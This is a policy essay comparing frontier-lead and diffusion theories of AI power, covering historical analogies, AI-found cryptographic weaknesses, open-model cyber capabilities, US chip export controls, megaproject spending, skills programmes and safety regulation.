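The atomic bomb is the usual counterexample, and Aschenbrenner relies on it. Ding and Dafoe accept that nuclear fission differs from electricity, because it had very few military uses. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The attacks required one specially trained bomber group and no changes to the rest of the armed forces. Japan surrendered within a week of the second bomb, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed.

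The atomic bomb helped to end the Second World War, but it was much less useful against the Soviet Union. America had a monopoly for four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. America's lead did not give it control over its main rival, partly because it had few bombs and partly because it was unwilling to start another war.

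AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make a lead either more or less valuable. Every bomb needed uranium or plutonium made in huge factories, while a program that disables an enemy's computers costs almost nothing to copy. Everyone could tell whether a country had tested a bomb, but AI improves gradually, so a government might not know when it was far enough ahead to act. The leader's rivals in AI are also months behind, compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bomb tests.

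Codebreaking is a closer analogy, because the advantage is knowledge and the side that has it keeps it secret. In 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped bring America into the war. Ding and Dafoe count this among the effects of electricity, but it fits their argument badly because a small office produced the result.

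The victim can end such an advantage by changing its codes. Britain had been reading the messages of Germany's Atlantic submarines until February 1942, when the German navy added a fourth wheel to their Enigma cipher machines. Britain then couldn't read the messages for about ten months.

Software flaws work in much the same way. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found one in Microsoft Windows, kept it secret and built a tool to exploit it. Hackers stole the tool and published it in April 2017. Other hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts that May. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

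In all these cases a single use can do enormous damage, and only a few people need to have the new capability. Slow adoption by the rest of the attacker's army or economy doesn't protect the victim. Diffusion theory explains advantages that build up over thousands of firms or units, so it is a poor guide to these cases.

### The discoveries of late 2026

AI has begun to produce secrets of this kind. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. In July, less than five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* had described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, but neither attack threatened any system in use.

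It isn't clear how serious the newly discovered encryption flaws are. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two American notices from 2 December. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint notice with two other federal bodies, it said it saw no immediate and widespread threat. The companies also say there is no immediate threat to the public.

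The companies promptly told the US government about the weaknesses, so it knew of them before its rivals did, unless a rival had found them independently. An intelligence agency could in principle use such knowledge to read foreign messages, including ones it had recorded years before, but no public evidence shows that one has. Victims who later adopt better cryptography protect only their new messages.

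How long such a lead lasts depends on how fast others can repeat the work. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. That lag is about twice the 93-day gap in general ability that Raschka measured in December.

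Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly shorter gap using different tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models are much cheaper to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards.

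These tests probably understate the lead of the best American laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers at first, and models that neither company had released found the cryptographic weaknesses. America's roughly sevenfold advantage in computing power also matters, because a country with more chips can search more software at once.

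### Defence still depends on diffusion

Finding a flaw first helps a defender only if the people at risk install the fix. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an August 2026 open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies called this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Its value depends on how quickly hospitals, water companies and everyone else can use it.

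Suppose defenders start fixing a flaw the day the leader finds it, and a rival finds it later. If defenders halve the number of unprotected machines every h months, the share still unprotected after t months is 0.5^(t/h).

| Time to halve the number of unprotected machines | Still unprotected after 3 months | After 6.5 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.1% | almost none |
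| 12 months | 84% | 69% | 25% |

With a lead of six and a half months, the first country is nearly safe when its rival catches up, while the second has fixed less than a third of its machines. Even a two-year lead would leave a quarter of the second country's machines exposed. A country that is good at diffusion can therefore get more protection from a short lead than another gets from a long one.

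The example is too optimistic about software, because publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. It didn't have to discover the flaws, so being six or seven months behind the frontier mattered little. Defenders would have had to get the published fixes installed before attackers could exploit them.

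Replacing cryptography takes longer than installing an ordinary update because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. New "post-quantum" standards exist, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect these because they rest on different mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted in July, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the move to new standards was already under way.

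Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. A rival six and a half months behind on the day of their announcement would catch up in late June 2027, just as the two companies were due to finish. The comparison is rough, because the cyber tests don't measure the ability to find new mathematics, and the companies made their discoveries some time before announcing them. But both companies are rich, expert and forewarned, so most hospitals and small firms will probably take longer to switch.

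### How long a lead has to last

Diffusion theory applies best to military power that depends on quantity. An army needs factories, supply systems and trained people to fight a long war with drones or artillery, and a few months' lead in AI would not provide them. Ding and Dafoe cite Michael Beckley's finding, from hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively. The theory is much less useful for espionage and sabotage, where a small team could read an enemy's messages or shut down a power station before the enemy knew of the vulnerability.

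A decisive military victory is harder to classify. Aschenbrenner imagines that the leader could disarm a nuclear rival, but such an attack has to succeed almost everywhere at once. If the rival has 200 missiles and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of disabling each one, two missiles survive on average, and the attacker disables all 200 only about 13 percent of the time. The attacker's odds would be better if one flaw in the command system could disable every missile, because the failures would no longer be independent.

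The method of attack also determines how long the lead must last. Six months might be enough to find and use a flaw in computers that the attacker can already reach. Tracking submarines across an ocean would probably require thousands of new sensors, and destroying the submarines would require weapons in the right places. Building and deploying all of this could take years. The present gap is too short for that unless the lead compounds or the rival fails to copy the technology, as Austria failed to copy the needle gun.

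## What each view implies for megaprojects, chip controls and skills

A government can't use the same money, chips and engineers both to advance the AI frontier and to spread AI through the economy. The two theories therefore lead to different policies, even when their supporters agree about how good American and Chinese models are.

### A national megaproject

Anyone who expects superintelligence to give one state a decisive lead can support a megaproject regardless of how quickly hospitals adopt AI. Their main problem is that rivals might sabotage it, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict. A megaproject is harder to justify as a route to economic leadership. It would buy chips, electricity and researchers for one laboratory or a few companies, but it would not help an insurer combine claims records held in six incompatible databases. Foreign competitors would also probably have a comparable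 model within months.

The Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book concludes that, if Ding is even partly right, more federal research money and new breakthroughs will not ultimately decide which superpower dominates the century. In *Tech Edge*, written for CSIS, Featherston (2026) similarly argues that technological leadership requires the ability to build at speed and scale and does not depend on any single breakthrough. The Soviet Union was good at projects with a single goal. Ding recalls in a podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but the United States built an economy around satellites.

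Narrow goals also attract money more easily than broad ones. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and $200 million for a fund to train people for the industry. It authorised more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, partly for science and engineering education, but appropriated only about $9 billion. Ding told The New Bazaar that the factories also got their money faster, and he blamed technical education's lack of a lobby.

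But firms can adopt only what somebody has invented, and a better agent might merge the insurer's databases by itself. The case for spending public money on the frontier is weaker, though, because private companies already spend heavily on it. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American output a year. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at 2.5 percent. A project that took the same share of today's output as Apollo did at its peak would cost about $134 billion a year and add only 16 percent to what companies already spend.

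A government could get a larger effect by taking over chips that companies already own. Epoch AI's estimate that pooling chips could bring larger training runs forward by about a year depends on this kind of concentration. But chips training the government's model can't run models for customers at the same time, so the project would directly slow diffusion.

Supporters can also point out that public research has benefits beyond its original purpose. In 1962 the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American firms made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. According to the economist John Tilton, the average price fell from $50 that year to $2.33 in 1968, when the military bought only 37 percent of output. By paying high prices for early chips, the government made cheaper ones possible for other buyers. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens (2023) found that increases in federal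 funding for non-defence research raised American productivity in the long run, but found much weaker evidence for defence research.

Apollo is a less encouraging example. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley (2023) found that research spending on the space race increased manufacturing in the industries and places that received it, but only by about as much as other government spending does. An AI project would also be less useful than the early chip programmes were as a source of customers, because AI companies already have plenty.

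Secrecy would reduce the spillovers further. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that these orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also hindered its commercial use and follow-on inventions. Secrecy meant to protect a megaproject's methods from Chinese spies would also keep them from American firms. A government that wanted spillovers could instead fund open research on problems that companies neglect, such as how to test AI systems for use in small hospitals.

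### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes the frontier argument for these controls, that advanced AI requires enormous computing power. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and by 2030 the largest models may need millions.

Ding calls the policy of stopping technology from leaking abroad "Fortress America" and would rather the United States run faster. He expects rivals to obtain the technology anyway, so he thinks a government that concentrates on leaks is neglecting adoption. But he told The New Bazaar that strict controls on a few militarily important technologies could be useful.

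Ding also thinks broad chip controls could be dangerous if they succeeded. The political scientist Michael Beckley has argued that countries become more aggressive when a long boom ends, and Ding fears that seriously damaging China's growth could make it more dangerous than a stable and prosperous China would be. This is hard to reconcile with his other objection, that the controls can't keep AI out of Chinese industry, because in that case they won't do much damage to Chinese growth. If they did seriously damage growth, they would have slowed diffusion, which is the source of economic power in his own theory.

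Supporters of diffusion theory could favour chip controls for economic reasons. Any number of firms can use the same stolen method, but companies need chips every time they use AI, and each chip can handle only so much work at a time. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) quotes the researcher Lennart Heim's view that a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time."

China is short of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They identified the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and calculated from that how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred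 fan blades and what looked like water vapour suggested which buildings were running. They combined this evidence with Huawei's chip sales to estimate the site's computing power.

Horinger would have about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12 percent at the top of the estimated range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, and Cottier and Bye think it will remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least then.

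One site is a poor guide to a whole country, but Huawei's total output is also small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to export controls. Huawei is particularly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so the gap in computing power available to companies is smaller than the gap in production.

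The controls have leaked badly. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary. RAND estimates that together they have the computing power of about a million H100s, roughly 12 times what Epoch AI finds at Horinger. By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 600,000 of its 910B chips and 907,000 of its 910Cs, which contain two dies each. Those chips contain about 2.4 million dies in total, so this one failure could have supplied most of them. The leak is good evidence that enforcement was poor, but it also suggests that China would have had far fewer chips if enforcement had worked.

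Chinese companies also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced a rule restricting this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, though many American companies are exempt. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026), reported that Chinese companies had obtained up to a quarter of their computing power by renting chips abroad. If they lost a quarter, a sixfold American advantage would become eightfold.

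Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. The looser policy lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the government ends remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip.

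| American policy | Advantage in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The American advantage in 2030 depends as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner. If Chinese chip production grew quickly under strict controls and slowly under loose ones, the American advantage would be fivefold either way. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* likewise links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and more efficient open models. But China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and Huawei still can't get enough memory, so the controls have probably slowed production more than they have encouraged it.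 CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese chips can run a finished model more easily than they can train a new one. SemiAnalysis' earlier *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system produced about 138 tokens a second per output stream in a two-hour sample.

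Software greatly reduced the chips' workload. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of the input, according to Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek Open-Sources Again, Speeding Up Domestic Computing* (2026). The chips had to process only about 2,750 new tokens per request. Zhong Xinlong, an analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated institute, told the newspaper that domestic chips could therefore take over ordinary work without matching the best foreign ones, which would leave more of the foreign chips for frontier research. DeepSeek chose the two-hour period and didn't say what share of its traffic the Huawei chips carried, so this is stronger evidence that the chips are usable than that China has enough of them.

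China's shortage of computing power will probably limit intensive use of AI more than first adoption. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten answers of 400 tokens uses 4,000 tokens of output. An agent that writes at DeepSeek's speed for eight hours produces about 4 million, a thousand times as many. If the United States has seven times China's computing power and a quarter of its people, it has 28 times as much per person. Cheap, efficient models reduce the disadvantage but are unlikely to remove it if agents become part of ordinary work. This is a good reason, within diffusion theory, to expect chip controls to slow China's productivity growth.

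Slowing AI's spread through China's economy may still be unwise. A government that justified controls in this way would be trying to hold back Chinese hospitals and shoe factories as well as weapons laboratories, which is a much more hostile aim than the one in the BIS notice. China can also retaliate by withholding materials. It restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, and according to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said renewed sales of Nvidia chips were necessary to get Chinese materials moving again.

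### Skills and adoption

Ding would rather spend money on the people and firms that have to use AI. In his Senate testimony, he argued that supporting community colleges might do at least as much for the country as training its best AI experts. He also proposed applied technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. In the podcast, he also suggested easier immigration for skilled workers and internships that universities and employers pay for jointly, as in Canada. He thinks access to foreign programmers helped the United States computerise faster than Japan.

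Programmes that advise firms have a fairly good record at raising productivity. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of American centres, has advised small manufacturers since the late 1980s. Ronald Jarmin (1999) found that over five years, output per worker grew between 3.4 and 16 percent more in plants that used such services than in similar plants that didn't. Firms that ask for advice may be more ambitious than others, which is hard to correct for. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in India by randomly choosing which textile plants received months of free management consulting. Productivity in those plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, although only 17 firms took part.

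The benefits of training can also outlast those of new equipment. Under the Marshall Plan, American officials took some Italian managers to the United States for training and helped other firms buy modern machines. Michela Giorcelli (2019) found that the training improved firms' performance for at least 15 years, while the gains from machines alone soon faded. This supports Ding's emphasis on skills, though the training was in management rather than engineering.

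There is less evidence that colleges can speed up diffusion. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that trained people for jobs in a particular industry, and found that participants earned 14 to 39 percent more in the year after training. The trials measured the trainees' pay, so they can't show whether employers adopted more technology or just hired these people instead of others. Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber (2015) attributed 30 to 50 percent of American productivity growth between 1990 and 2010 to foreign scientists, engineers and programmers. That estimate seems high, but even a tenth of it would be a large benefit, and admitting these workers costs the government very little.

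None of these studies tested AI training, and it is hard to know what to teach. Ding told The New Bazaar that a programme designed two or three years earlier might have concentrated on image recognition and missed large language models. He also thinks using agents may require clear communication as much as engineering. This uncertainty is a reason to let colleges try different courses, as American universities did with computer science, instead of giving every university the same AI degree.

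American policy in 2025 and 2026 followed some of this advice. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck and proposed places where firms could test AI under lighter rules. In the Hoover Institution podcast, Chorzempa cited the plan as an example of American support for adoption as well as frontier development. President Trump had already ordered more AI teaching in schools. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to have small-business centres advise firms on AI. The Labor Department published guidance on AI literacy the next month.

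Other decisions went against Ding's advice. In the spring of 2025 the Trump administration refused to renew funding for ten Manufacturing Extension Partnership centres, then gave them a temporary reprieve, and its 2026 budget proposed ending the programme. The programme was costing the federal government about $175 million a year, less than companies now spend on data centres in two hours. The administration announced in May that it would revoke some Chinese students' visas, though Trump later said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September it imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire foreign engineers.

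Drezner argued in the roundtable with his colleagues that few politicians will work for gains that arrive decades later. Some gains come sooner, as they did in the Indian textile plants. But a small improvement in thousands of firms is less visible than a new chip factory, so politicians have a second reason to prefer the factory.

Ding also wants Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on new technology from 1972 to 1995. The Government Accountability Office has had a team doing similar work since 2019, so the change would be smaller than it sounds. Independent advisers could correct exaggerated claims about China, but they can also underestimate it, as Ding did when he put Chinese language models years behind.

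### Safety rules and the race with China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that safety rules would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump made a version of this argument in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which he said were too burdensome for companies trying to win the race.

Ding told the Senate that such claims "do not hold water". He was partly relying on a long American lead. If Chinese models were two years behind, a rule that delayed American models by three months would use up an eighth of the lead. The same delay would use up nearly all of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December 2026.

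Diffusion theory offers a better defence because it implies that a short delay at the frontier is unimportant for economic growth. In the slow version of the two-country example, country A gains at most 2 percentage points of output a year from the new technology, so it never loses more than half a point from a three-month delay. In the fast version, the loss could briefly reach 5 points. The defence also assumes that leads don't compound. If three months could decide who first automated AI research, the loss from a pause would be much larger.

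According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict chip controls think AI that can build its own successors is dangerous enough to justify limits on the speed of development, but that America can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. On this view, strict chip controls make safety rules feasible. In diffusion theory, some rules on America's leading laboratories are feasible with or without chip controls, because ordinary firms take years to absorb each new model.

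Rules on the firms that use AI could be much more costly. In the slow version, if extra paperwork made AI spread 10 percent more slowly in country A, A would reach the halfway point more than three years late, and its output in year 30 would be 14 percent above the starting level instead of 20 percent. A government that believed diffusion decides national power might therefore leave laboratories alone and press hospitals, banks and schools to adopt AI before they could check that it worked. It could also weaken privacy rules or protect companies from lawsuits when their systems cause harm.

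But some rules help a technology spread. In 1894 an engineer set up what became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment for American insurers worried about fires. A factory owner who couldn't judge the wiring could look for equipment that had passed the tests. Hospitals that can't judge an AI system might adopt one more readily if an independent body had tested it, although a slow or badly designed test would slow adoption.

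A diffusion race would also carry different dangers from a frontier race. When only a few laboratories build frontier models, regulators know whom to inspect. Once thousands of firms run agents with access to payments, medical records or power stations, many more people can make mistakes, and a flaw in one popular model can affect every firm that uses it at once. Cheap open models help small firms adopt AI, but they also help criminals, because users can remove the safeguards. Ding worries that competition with China is already making it harder to prevent accidents with powerful AI systems, because some of that work requires the two countries to cooperate.
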